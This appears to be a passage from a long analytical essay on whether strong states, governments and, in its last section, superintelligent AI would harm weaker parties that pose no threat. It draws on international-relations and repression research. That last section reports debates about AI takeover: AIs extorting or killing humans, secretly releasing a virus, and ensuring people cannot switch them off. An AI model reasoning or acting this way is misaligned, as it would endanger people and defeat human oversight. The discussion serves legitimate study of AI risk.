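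In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that the unipolar system was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. He reasoned that no other state would try to fight a war or sustain a long rivalry against the United States, because none could hope to win. The other major powers could also worry less about one another, because the United States had both the means and a reason to settle their quarrels. His argument mainly concerned relations among strong states, and he thought it applied less well to a regional power and a weaker neighbour that lacked close ties to the United States.

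Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when only one exists, but points out that this power can still fight weaker states. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. To compare this with earlier periods, Monteiro counted great-power years, adding one for each year that each great power existed.

| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
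|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The comparison exaggerates the change in American behaviour. The Cold War column averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which spent far fewer years in wars between states. The 14 years of war in that column match the combined length of the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. If those are the wars Monteiro counted, the United States was at war in 13 of 44 years, or 30 percent, so its share of years at war roughly doubled after the Cold War.

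Eleven of the 13 later years came from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In the decade before those attacks, the United States fought wars between states only in 1991 and 1999. Supporters of the fear view can therefore say that it was fairly restrained while it felt safe and became much more aggressive after it was attacked. Critics can answer that no state could have conquered or seriously weakened the United States in 2003, when it invaded Iraq.

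Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, studied American interventions over a longer period, using statistical models that account for the effect of earlier interventions on later ones. They found that interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. They argue that unipolarity may lead the dominant state into more military disputes without making the rest of the world more violent.

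The Soviet Union threatened the United States but also restrained it, because an attack on a Soviet ally could have led to nuclear war. The Soviet collapse made the United States safer and made attacking other countries less risky. In the accounting rule for when the strong attack, the harm averted and the risk of attacking both fell. The rise in interventions suggests that the lower risk often mattered more.

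### Weak states without a patron

Monteiro's explanation for the wars begins with weak states losing protection. During the Cold War, a weak state in a dispute with one superpower could turn to the other, but after 1991 it had no such option. It also could not be sure that the United States would stay content with the existing order. Most weak states went along with American wishes and gave up some freedom in foreign policy. A few refused, often because the United States had allied with a neighbour they had fought.

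A state that refuses has to defend itself, and its best protection is a nuclear weapon that could survive a first strike. The dominant state could probably never again coerce or overthrow a government that had such a weapon, and other countries might start arming too. The dominant state therefore demands that the weak state stop developing it, and may attack before the weapon is ready.

The weak state may refuse even if it expects to lose a war. Suppose its government values a working nuclear deterrent at 100, has a 30 percent chance of keeping its weapons programme through a war, and would lose 20 in the fighting. Refusing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, while giving in is worth 0. This state is in a similar position to the moderately dangerous poor in the earlier example of repression.

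Wars can also begin because a weak state misjudges what the dominant one will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, convinced that the United States would not oppose him. After an American-led coalition drove his army out, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said, "We don't have a patron anymore." When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 over its treatment of Kosovo, Serbia hoped for Russian support, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

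Iraq and Serbia were probably easier to attack because they lacked a patron. Yet both governments were using force against someone weaker, so these wars are poor evidence that the United States attacks harmless states. Kuwait and the Kosovo Albanians benefited from American power, as Wohlforth would expect.

Iran and North Korea both worked on nuclear technology during the 1990s. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States has not attacked it since. Iran had not built a weapon by June 2025, when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. The contrast fits Monteiro's account, but North Korea is also allied with China and has enough artillery to devastate Seoul.

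If the dominant state tries to preserve the existing order or change it in its own favour, Monteiro expects it to fight weak states that resist. If it withdraws, he expects other states to fight among themselves, so weak states are not necessarily safer when the strongest state leaves them alone.

Monteiro offers these cases as illustrations, because the unipolar period was too short for a proper test. His theory also assumes that other states are free enough to resist. He says it would no longer apply if one state could control the foreign policy of all the others.

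### Unequal pairs of states

The United States after 1991 is only one case. Other researchers have compared large numbers of pairs of states (dyads) to see whether unequal pairs fight less often than equal ones.

Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one state was far stronger than the other. Four other conditions mattered more. Being neighbours raised the likelihood of war most, followed by the lack of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of a democratic government. The presence of a major power also made war more likely, but mattered less than the difference in strength.

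Bremer's results also show how easily such comparisons can mislead. When he looked at each condition separately, the data generally suggested that allies and economically advanced states were more likely to fight, but alliances and advanced economies were associated with peace once he analysed all the conditions together. Allies, for example, are often neighbours, and neighbours have more to fight about.

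Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that most studies fail to account properly for the size of countries. He used a gravity model, in which countries, like physical masses, interact more the larger and closer they are. Powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight. Hegre found that size and distance predicted conflict better than any other factor in studies of this kind.

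After he controlled for size, unequal pairs still appeared less likely to fight. But an increase in one country's power raised the risk of conflict overall, because the effect of its greater power outweighed the effect of the greater inequality. Both can be true, as in a hypothetical formula where the risk of conflict is the square root of the product of the two states' strengths, divided by the fourth root of the ratio of the stronger to the weaker.

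| Stronger state | Weaker state | Effect of size | Divided by effect of inequality | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 1.41 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 1.19 | 5.9 |

The second and third pairs are equally lopsided, but the third is twice as likely to fight because both states are bigger. Starting from the first pair, the risk rises if one state grows from 10 to 40 and falls if one shrinks from 10 to 5. Studies that record only the ratio between two states cannot show whether a strong state gained power or a weak one lost it.

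Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that equal strength causes conflict between states. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up, so neighbours are often of similar age and strength, and their relative strength then changes little. The conditions in which they became states could therefore explain both their equal strength and their disputes. When Gibler controlled for any one of several measures of those conditions, the link between equal strength and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He also found no link between equal strength and war.

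The case that unequal pairs of states fight less is weak. Bremer and Hegre both found some effect, but it was modest in Bremer's ranking, and Hegre's results show that it can coexist with a greater risk from rising power. Gibler attributes the effect to history.

### Peace through concession

Even a strong link between inequality and peace would not show that powerful states treat weak ones leniently. A weak state that expects to lose a war may give the strong one what it wants, like the weakened tribe in the earlier example of bargaining with settlers. Records of wars and military disputes leave out concessions that states make before anyone threatens or uses force.

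Economic pressure is especially easy to miss in such records. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that countries controlling the central points of global networks, such as the banking system that handles dollar payments, can cut others off or watch what they do. They called this weaponised interdependence. These networks can give a few countries much more leverage than the rest, even though they once seemed to make all countries depend on one another.

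Allies are also vulnerable to pressure from a dominant state, and a count of wars would miss it. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. European officials said they had considered security and the war in Ukraine as well as trade. The dispute involved no threat of invasion, and the EU's economy is large enough to retaliate, but its members relied on the United States for defence.

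A weak state may also resist a small demand because it expects more demands to follow. Todd Sechser's article *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that this makes it harder for very powerful states to get what they want through threats. Some wars between unequal states may therefore start because the strong cannot convince the weak that they will show restraint after a concession.

Peace between unequal states can thus have at least three explanations. The stronger state may want nothing from the weaker one, it may want something and choose not to take it, or it may already have what it wants. Only the second is leniency, and researchers cannot use statistics on war to distinguish it from the other two.

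### Dissent and repression

Governments usually have far more power over their own subjects than over other states, and there is more evidence on how they use power at home. Researchers define repression broadly. Christian Davenport's review *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) covers restrictions on protest and strikes, unfair treatment by police and courts, and violations of personal integrity, such as torture, disappearances and mass killing.

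When people challenge a government, it usually responds with force or other repression. Davenport named this pattern, one of the most consistent findings in research on repression, the "law of coercive responsiveness". *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* notes that the law appears in almost every political science article on repression, but that much of this research assumes leaders are fighting for survival and does little to explain how they decide which groups are dangerous. The paper argues that governments target capable groups before those that demand a lot but can achieve little.

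The type of challenge makes a large difference. *The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* examined what made state terror, meaning severe violence by the government, more likely to begin in 149 countries from 1977 to 2002. Guerrilla warfare raised the risk, but demonstrations, strikes, riots and revolutions did not. In *Explaining Government Repression in Africa*, Salehyan and Hendrix used a database of protests, riots and other conflicts across the continent and found that governments were more likely to use force against events that posed a greater threat to the central government.

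These findings are good evidence for the view that fear makes powerful agents harsh, at least when they punish or attack. They do not show how governments treat people who never challenge them. A state may go years without using violence against quiet farmers and still tax them heavily or sell their land to a mining company, and a database of protests and police violence would record neither.

Governments can also respond to a threat by making concessions. In 1832, English elites extended the vote to some people and sent troops against others. A government that gives in early may never appear in the data as one that faced serious dissent.

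### Leaders who are secure in office

If fear drives repression, leaders who are sure of keeping power should repress less. Ritter (2014) tested this in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, using records of events in all states from 1990 to 2004. She began with a mathematical model in which a government and a group disagree over a policy, each side's actions affect the other's, and the government represses to stay in office. Her statistical analysis then separated whether a government represses from how severe the repression is once it begins.

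Leaders with more job security were less likely to repress anyone, which supports the fear view. But when they did, the violations were more severe, which goes against it.

It is unclear whether secure or insecure leaders do more harm overall. For example, an insecure leader who represses in 40 percent of years and harms 1,000 people each time would harm an average of 400 people a year. A secure leader who represses in 20 percent of years would harm an average of 300 a year if each episode had 1,500 victims, but 600 if each had 3,000. A study that measured only how often leaders repress would rank the secure leader as more lenient in both cases.

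Secure leaders may be harsher because they can expect to get away with it, or because they would lose many future years in office if a challenge succeeded. Or perhaps people rarely challenge a secure leader unless they are unusually determined or desperate. The few conflicts would then be unusually serious, so leaders might respond more severely.

Job security is also different from having harmless subjects. A leader may be secure because a loyal army can crush any revolt, because voters are satisfied, or because the opposition is disorganised. Secure leaders in Maner and Mead's experiments had little to gain by mistreating their groups. But a dictator who expects to rule for decades may still want his subjects' land or obedience. Ritter's results therefore show that security reduces one form of harm without making rulers gentle in general.

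### Guerrillas and civilians

Governments sometimes kill civilians who pose little danger themselves because those civilians help someone who does. In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 to find out when governments commit mass killing, which they defined as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. The title refers to Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in.

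Guerrillas are hard to find and defeat in battle, and they often depend on local people for food, shelter and information, whereas conventional armies usually have their own supply lines. A government may therefore attack the population that supports the guerrillas. Valentino and colleagues found that mass killing was more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and especially likely when the guerrillas had strong popular support or posed a major military threat. They concluded that mass killing is often a calculated strategy, which makes explanations based only on ethnic hatred or undisciplined soldiers less convincing.

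In the early 1980s, during Guatemala's civil war, the army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages in areas where leftist guerrillas were active. A truth commission supported by the United Nations reported in 1999 that more than 200,000 people were killed or disappeared in the war. Of the victims it identified, 83 percent were Maya, and it found the state responsible for 93 percent of the violations it documented. It also found that the army had greatly exaggerated the guerrillas' strength and treated whole Maya communities as allies of the guerrillas.

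In such a war, even an unarmed family can be in danger because it grows food that guerrillas might take, whether or not it wants to feed them. Being useful protects people from a ruler who wants their taxes, but it can get them killed when they are more useful to his enemy. Killing for resource rents is different because the victims may die for their claim to oil or minerals, even with no guerrillas nearby.

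The guerrilla cases support the view that threat causes much of the worst violence against the weak. If the insurgency ended, the government would lose this reason to kill. But an individual villager cannot end it, so the finding offers little hope to people who already pose no threat themselves.

### Does the threat or the repression come first?

Repression can also produce the dissent that seems to explain it. When police beat marchers, more people can join the next march, and the police can respond with more force. In a guerrilla war, an army that burns villages may drive the survivors to join the rebels. A country with much dissent and much repression would fit the law of coercive responsiveness even if the government had used force before anyone threatened it.

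Governments also repress people to prevent dissent. They ban parties, arrest organisers and station police where they expect trouble. Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad (now Monroe) argued in 2016 that this makes the relationship between dissent and repression difficult to observe, because both sides act on what they expect the other to do. Ritter and Monroe (2024), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, corrected the 2016 article's statistical results, but this difficulty does not depend on the exact estimates.

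One possible solution is to find something that affects repression only by changing how much people protest. Heavy rain, for instance, keeps some protesters at home. If police are less violent on rainy days, the drop in protest might explain it. But rain is an imperfect test because it also makes policing harder and can ruin crops, which may create new grievances.

Preventive repression can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Two governments might be equally willing to hurt their opponents. The first allows people to organise, faces 100 protests a year and uses force against 30 of them. The second jails every organiser in its first year and faces no protests for the next nine. Over those nine years, the first would look much harsher, although people under the second may stay quiet only because they remember what happened to the organisers.

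## Why weakness today may not reassure the strong

A government that jails organisers before anyone has marched fears what they may be able to do later. The view that fear makes the strong harsh therefore predicts gentle treatment only if the weak will stay harmless and the strong know it. Even a weak party that wishes no one harm may not meet these conditions.

### Preemption and prevention

Preemption means striking first because one expects an attack soon. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), compares it to the problem of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. The usual remedy, retaliation, also fails because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

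Suppose two such rivals dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. If whoever strikes first wins 65 percent of the time, each expects 55 from striking first, and no division of 100 can give both that much. If the first striker wins only 55 percent of the time, each expects 45, so neither gains by attacking if they split it equally.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of moving first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He also doubts that a Stag Hunt, like the first-strike game described earlier, would often lead to war, since two governments that both prefer peace should be able to reach it by talking.

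Disarmament works well against preemption, because there is no urgent need to attack an unarmed opponent. But prevention means striking now because the other side may become dangerous later, so the victim's current weakness makes this a good time to attack. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon agrees that preventive motives seem more common than preemptive ones, but cites the political scientist Jack Levy's argument that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own.

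### A promise the weak cannot keep

Because war is wasteful, there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may still fight because of a commitment problem, in which the growing side cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger.

Suppose a strong side and a weak side share an income of 100 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the remaining income. The strong side would win today with probability 0.9, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to it.

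If the strong side's chance of winning falls to 0.5 next period, the weak side could then get 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 by fighting, so it will insist on at least that much. Under peace, the strong side can then get at most 100 today and 60 next period. This total of 160 is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. If the strong side's chance falls only to 0.7, the weak side can insist on just 20. Peace is then worth up to 180 to the strong side, which is more than it expects from attacking now, so it waits.

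In the first case, war leaves the weak side with 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10. Both sides would do better if the weak side took 25 next period and left the strong side with 175. The weak side would gladly promise this today, but the strong side knows that the weak side could get 40 next period.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown: war follows if the amount the growing side could secure by fighting rises by more than the war would waste. In the example, that amount rises by 30, from 10 to 40, and the war wastes 20. In the milder case it rises by only 10, which is too little to meet the condition. Powell finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's work on voting rights, where the elite is the side whose power will recover.

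Neither side in this example misjudges the other's motives, so better mutual understanding would not prevent the war. In Fearon's account, the strong side fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side has grown, and it may not expect an attack at all. A weak party can therefore give the strong a reason to attack even if it is entirely peaceful. Fearon's illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a harder bargain with a country that needed it.

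### Harmless now, dangerous later

The same arithmetic shows why a party that is helpless today may be in more danger than one that can already fight.

| Weak side's chance of winning now | Its chance next period | Value to the strong of fighting now | Most the strong can get from peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 190 | 185 | attack |
| 10% | 50% | 170 | 160 | attack |
| 10% | 30% | 170 | 180 | wait |
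| 40% | 40% | 110 | 130 | wait |

The strong side attacks a neighbour that has no chance of winning today because that neighbour will have a one-in-four chance tomorrow. It spares a neighbour whose chance stays at 40 percent, even though it has to give that neighbour 70 to prevent a fight. The helpless neighbour is still a threat, because threat includes possible later harm. Some AI researchers worry that humans would be in a similar position, because they could not defeat a very capable AI but might build a rival to it.

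Part of this result comes from the two-period set-up, in which a war today decides twice as much income as a war tomorrow. If the game never ends and the players are patient, the starting balance of power hardly affects how large a shift in power must be to cause war. *Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) restores the effect by assuming, more realistically, that fighting a weak state costs less than fighting a strong one and has a more certain outcome.

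Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that slow, persistent growth can also lead to a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. This matters because Powell's condition concerns large, rapid shifts, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts of that kind exceedingly rare.

### Evidence from wars and from the laboratory

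Testing the argument requires knowing what leaders expected, but records of military strength show only what happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that a state was more likely to start a war against another state whose expected chance of winning a future war between them had risen. Leaders may not have believed what the model forecast, but this is still a more direct test than one based on growth that perhaps nobody foresaw.

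Schub studied pairs of states in which one side could expect its relative power to decline, mostly rivals of states with nuclear programmes. Preventive conflict was more likely where the declining side started with a larger advantage. In an early presentation of the results, moving from a nearly equal pair, such as Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, such as the United States and Iraq, raised the estimated probability of preventive conflict by about 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 percent. However, states that choose to start nuclear programmes when facing a far stronger enemy may already be on worse terms with it.

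An experiment can assign the shift in power at random. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had Chinese students play a bargaining game with two stages, each worth 10 tokens. A rising player offered a share to a declining player, who could accept it or fight for all 20 tokens, with each side losing 5 tokens in a fight. The rising player could not start a fight, so the declining player did not have to fear an attack.

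In the main version, the declining player would win a fight 80 percent of the time in the first stage and 30 percent in the second. Fighting at once was worth an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the 10 the rising player could offer at most in that stage. A second version lowered the declining player's first-stage chance to 70 percent, which made fighting worth 9 tokens, so a generous offer could prevent a fight. A third version kept the 80 percent chance but made the rising player's promises about the second stage binding.

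| Version | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift, promises not binding | war | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | peace | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding promises | peace | 44.3% |

The preventive motive clearly mattered. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, 46.8 percent of declining players still fought if the shift in power was large, compared with 25.1 percent if it was smaller. Non-binding promises had no detectable effect, and the declining players were right to ignore them. In the main version, rising players offered an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and 0.47 in the second, when they had the upper hand.

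Most of the fighting occurred where theory predicted peace. Some of it was a response to low offers, and some players may have fought over fairness. Letting players talk beforehand reduced fighting, as did keeping the same pairs together for the whole experiment. Making fighting very costly almost eliminated it when the rising player's first offer was large enough.

### What the strong can see

A weak party can often choose whether to become dangerous, for example by starting a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace prevails if the strong can see that choice perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters the weak from arming. If the strong cannot see it, the weak may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once it is too late to stop them. The strong know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the weak are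 arming.

To illustrate with the earlier numbers, suppose the strong side's chance of winning next period will be 0.7 if the weak side does not arm and 0.5 if it does. If the strong side can see whether the weak side is arming, then arming leads to a war that leaves the weak side with 10, while staying unarmed gives it 20, so it does not arm. But it could get 40 by arming in secret.

The strong side would get 180 from peace with an unarmed neighbour, 160 from peace with an armed one, and 170 from attacking. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its neighbour is secretly arming, peace is worth 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 160 = 168 on average, so it attacks. If its estimate is accurate, four in ten such attacks will hit a neighbour that was not arming. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons of mass destruction, and its own inspectors later found no stockpiles.

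A weak party therefore has good reason to let the strong inspect it. Subordinate mongooses have no comparable way to show that they are harmless. But inspection helps only if the weak party can choose not to become stronger. If a growing population or economy will make it stronger anyway, inspection only helps the strong see that more clearly.

### Cheaper ways to be safe

Instead of attacking to prevent future danger, the strong can monitor the weak, disarm them, rely on a guarantee, or make either side dependent on continued peace. The table applies several of these options to the case where the strong side's chance falls to 0.5 and it would otherwise attack.

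| Change to the example | Most the strong can get from peace | Value of fighting now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 170 | attack |
| Inspection costing 4 keeps the weak side's chance at 30% | 176 | 170 | wait |
| A guarantor holds the weak side to 25 next period | 175 | 170 | wait |
| The weak side borrows 15 and pays it to the strong side now | 175 | 170 | wait |
| War would destroy supplies worth 15 to the strong side | 160 | 155 | wait |

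Monitoring requires the strong to supply inspectors, patrols and attention for as long as the danger lasts, and it may also require some pressure. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder argues that limited containment short of war gives rising states less reason to fake friendly intentions, so their cooperation reveals more about what they actually intend.

If the weak cannot rebuild, the strong lose little by disarming them. The weak may agree to disarm, since in the example they get 20 if they stay weak and 10 if the strong side attacks. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes let their rivals take compensating territory for this reason. But the strong may then ask for more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because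 the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded. Rome made its harshest demand on Carthage only after the city had given up its weapons.

A guarantee needs someone who can hold the weak to their promise after they have grown stronger. An outside power able to do that might also constrain the strong, who may not want it nearby, and a party stronger than everyone else may find no suitable guarantor. Borrowing is a partial substitute because it lets the weak pay the strong now out of their future gains, though someone must still make the weak repay the loan. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* analyses how bond markets change the incentive for preventive war through such borrowing.

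When the strong depend on the weak for supplies, that dependence can protect the weak, but it also exposes the strong to the risk that the weak may raise the price or stop delivering. Monteiro and Debs note an argument that trade supports peace only while states do not fear that their partners will cut them off. If Fearon is right about the Gulf War, American dependence on oil was a reason to fight Iraq. The strong can avoid that risk by making the weak depend on them instead, perhaps for fuel or food, but this does not protect the weak.

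### When supervision costs more than killing

A strong state pays for a war once, but it has to pay for supervising a weaker state every year. Powell shows that a state may prefer war even when it could deter its enemy for ever, if deterrence would cost more than fighting. President Eisenhower expressed this worry in a 1953 letter about the Soviet Union. He wrote that if the cost of staying far enough ahead continued indefinitely, it would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He did not start that war, but he thought the United States might have to consider it.

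Suppose killing a weak group would set the strong back the equivalent of 30 units of income, counting losses in the fighting and any concern for the victims, while supervising the group would take 2 units a year. If the strong value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, supervising forever is equivalent to losing 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 units today, so they supervise. If they value it at 0.95, the total is 40, so they lose less by killing. Greater patience therefore makes the strong more dangerous to a group that is a yearly loss to them, although it made Olson's ruler gentler.

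The weak can change this by being useful. If they supply something worth 1 a year, the patient ruler loses only 20 in total by supervising them, so he lets them live. Caring more about them would have the same effect, because he would lose more by killing them. Greater power may not help, because it makes both supervision and killing easier, and an indifferent party will still choose whichever is easier. A victor who spares the losers must still supervise them, since they may recover.

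Whether permanent supervision counts as leniency depends on which kind of conduct one measures. The strong are lenient in that they could attack but don't. But they also take something from the weak side. In the example, supervision reduces what it could have had next period from 40 to 20, and in practice supervision may restrict where people live, what they learn and whom they can meet. Inspectors who only count missiles take much less than guards who run a country's towns.

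Supervision can also outlast any bad intentions the weak had. If the strong side would have attacked because the weak would grow, it has the same reason not to release them later, however well they have behaved. The guards and records it needs to prevent rearmament also make it easier to take land or labour. Restrictions beyond what safety requires are a form of taking, even if the strong call them the merciful alternative to war.

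## Whether an AI would have reason to harm humans who cannot threaten it

An AI far more capable than people would face the same choice between supervising them, killing them and leaving them alone. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks it would mostly leave them alone. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes letting AIs own property and sign contracts, so that AIs whose goals differ from people's would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. The discussion under the essay turned to what would happen once AIs did most of the world's work and had little to fear from anyone.

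### Easier to harm, but less reason to

Barnett accepts that people would become easier to eliminate as they lost economic and political influence. But he thinks AIs would also have less reason to eliminate them, because people who control very little can't get in an AI's way. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's goals. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who strongly disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

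The Shompen are hunter-gatherers with no influence over Indian policy, but the government wants the bay on their island. Barnett's argument concerns only one part of the rule for when the strong attack, which is the harm an attack would avert. That harm shrinks as the weak lose influence, but the strong also lose less by attacking them, and what the weak own may be worth as much as ever.

Barnett raises a similar objection. People have no quarrel with wild animals but kill them when clearing forests and building roads, because keeping the animals safe would be expensive. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment for humans. People can talk, plan, trade and make agreements, so AIs could fit them into a shared social system. AIs may also adopt a norm against harming less capable agents, because each AI could one day be weaker than a newer one. Barnett thinks people protect the elderly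 partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Finally, people might keep up with AIs by enhancing their own abilities or copying their minds onto computers.

These reasons offer limited protection. The Carthaginians could also negotiate, but their agreement with Rome did not save their city. An AI that expects other AIs to overtake it has reason to favor a norm that protects weaker agents. But AIs could agree to protect outdated AIs and leave humans out, since no AI will become human the way young people become old. Enhancement might restore people's influence, but it would also make them a rising power, and so a possible target for a preventive attack.

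Barnett was answering Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had argued in the same discussion that people would eventually have nothing to bargain with. Barnett had cited Fearon's work on why rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, and Byrnes replied that the settlement may amount to extortion. Like the weakened tribe bargaining with settlers in the earlier example, people would have to give up more as the AIs had less to lose from a war. By the end of Byrnes's scenario, the AIs offer people a painless death if they don't resist, which is still better for both sides than a fight.

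Sometimes no settlement is possible. Byrnes imagines an AI that could expect to double its wealth if the people it had a contract with fell ill and died. It might secretly release a virus even with a 40 percent chance of getting caught, but it may be unable to announce the threat and ask for payment. If people did pay, the same AI or another one could later demand much more.

Barnett thinks that even extortion would leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the world so much richer. He expects people to have something like a comfortable retirement, though he says he has not fully defended this view. But people would not be guaranteed a share of the new wealth, and those who supplied nothing the AIs needed and could not resist them could end up with less than they have now. Byrnes later repeated that AIs with no care for people would all gain by agreeing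 to kill them and take their property. He isn't reassured by the record of companies and governments either, because the humans who run them need breathable air like everyone else.

### What an indifferent AI would take

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) that being unimportant would not protect humans from a truly indifferent AI if more resources would help it achieve its goals. He starts from a remark by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI does not have to hate you to kill you, because "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

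Living things store a lot of energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. An AI could use that energy to think or build faster. Speed matters, in Soares's account, because the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts sooner can reach more of them.

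The sun and the asteroids contain far more energy and material than life on Earth does, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI will take Earth's resources too, as long as they are worth more than the effort of collecting them. The indifferent party in the earlier example seized land for the same reason, however rich it already was. An AI could also kill people by surrounding the sun with machinery to capture its light, which would freeze Earth.

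Some people expect an AI to keep humans alive because they are useful, as people keep cows. Soares answers that people keep cows only because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat, cow numbers may collapse. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and horses with no economic use survive because some people like having them around. Usefulness also does little to protect individual cows, since people raise most beef cattle for slaughter.

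*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this reasoning to human work. A person and a chess program together play better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Even if a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost everything) wanted a variety of opinions, it could get more variety for less energy by designing different AI minds. In Emerson's terms, people would have almost no leverage over such an AI because it could easily get elsewhere what they supply.

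This is a strong objection to relying on people's usefulness, but it doesn't settle how long they would remain useful. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and repair robots would be worse off if it killed them, even if it planned to replace them later.

### The threat that remains

Soares also doubts that people would ever become completely harmless. A humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, which might endanger the first. The first AI would therefore have a reason to harm people before they could do so, and people would have difficulty convincing it that they would keep a promise never to try. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to monitor people who kept looking for ways around the monitoring.

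Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a similar danger from an AI that strongly wants to preserve itself. It might first end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never switch it off. The extreme case would be killing everyone, which "would guarantee that we can pose no further threat". Such an AI might make a deal with people while it was too weak to defeat them, but the deal would probably last only until it had the means to take over.

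Bengio and colleagues think invasive species are a better comparison for AI than predators are. A predator needs its prey to survive, so it would endanger itself by wiping the prey out. An invasive species competes with a native species for the same niche and can survive without it. Companies are likewise designing AI to do work that people do now.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, disagreed with Soares in the comments under the 2023 post. He thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but would give a very powerful AI a negligible advantage. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity.

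Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every person, and that running them would take little compute compared with the energy that human bodies use. The same AIs could look after people's homes and control the local technology. These guards would be copies of systems that the AI society already used everywhere else, which answers much of Soares's worry about monitoring.

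Guarding against people would still use some of an AI's resources, even if very little. Suppose the guards use a trillionth of its resources and leave a one-in-a-billion chance that people somehow make it lose everything. Together, these are equivalent to losing about a billionth of what it has. An AI that values people's survival at more than that will keep the guards, but an indifferent one will kill everyone if doing so uses up less than that.

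Christiano and Shulman therefore show that even a little care for people would outweigh the remaining threat, but not that an AI with no such care would leave them alone. Even a little care might not be enough for the AI that Bengio and colleagues describe, if it put its own survival above everything else and considered any reduction in risk worthwhile.

### What it would cost to spare people

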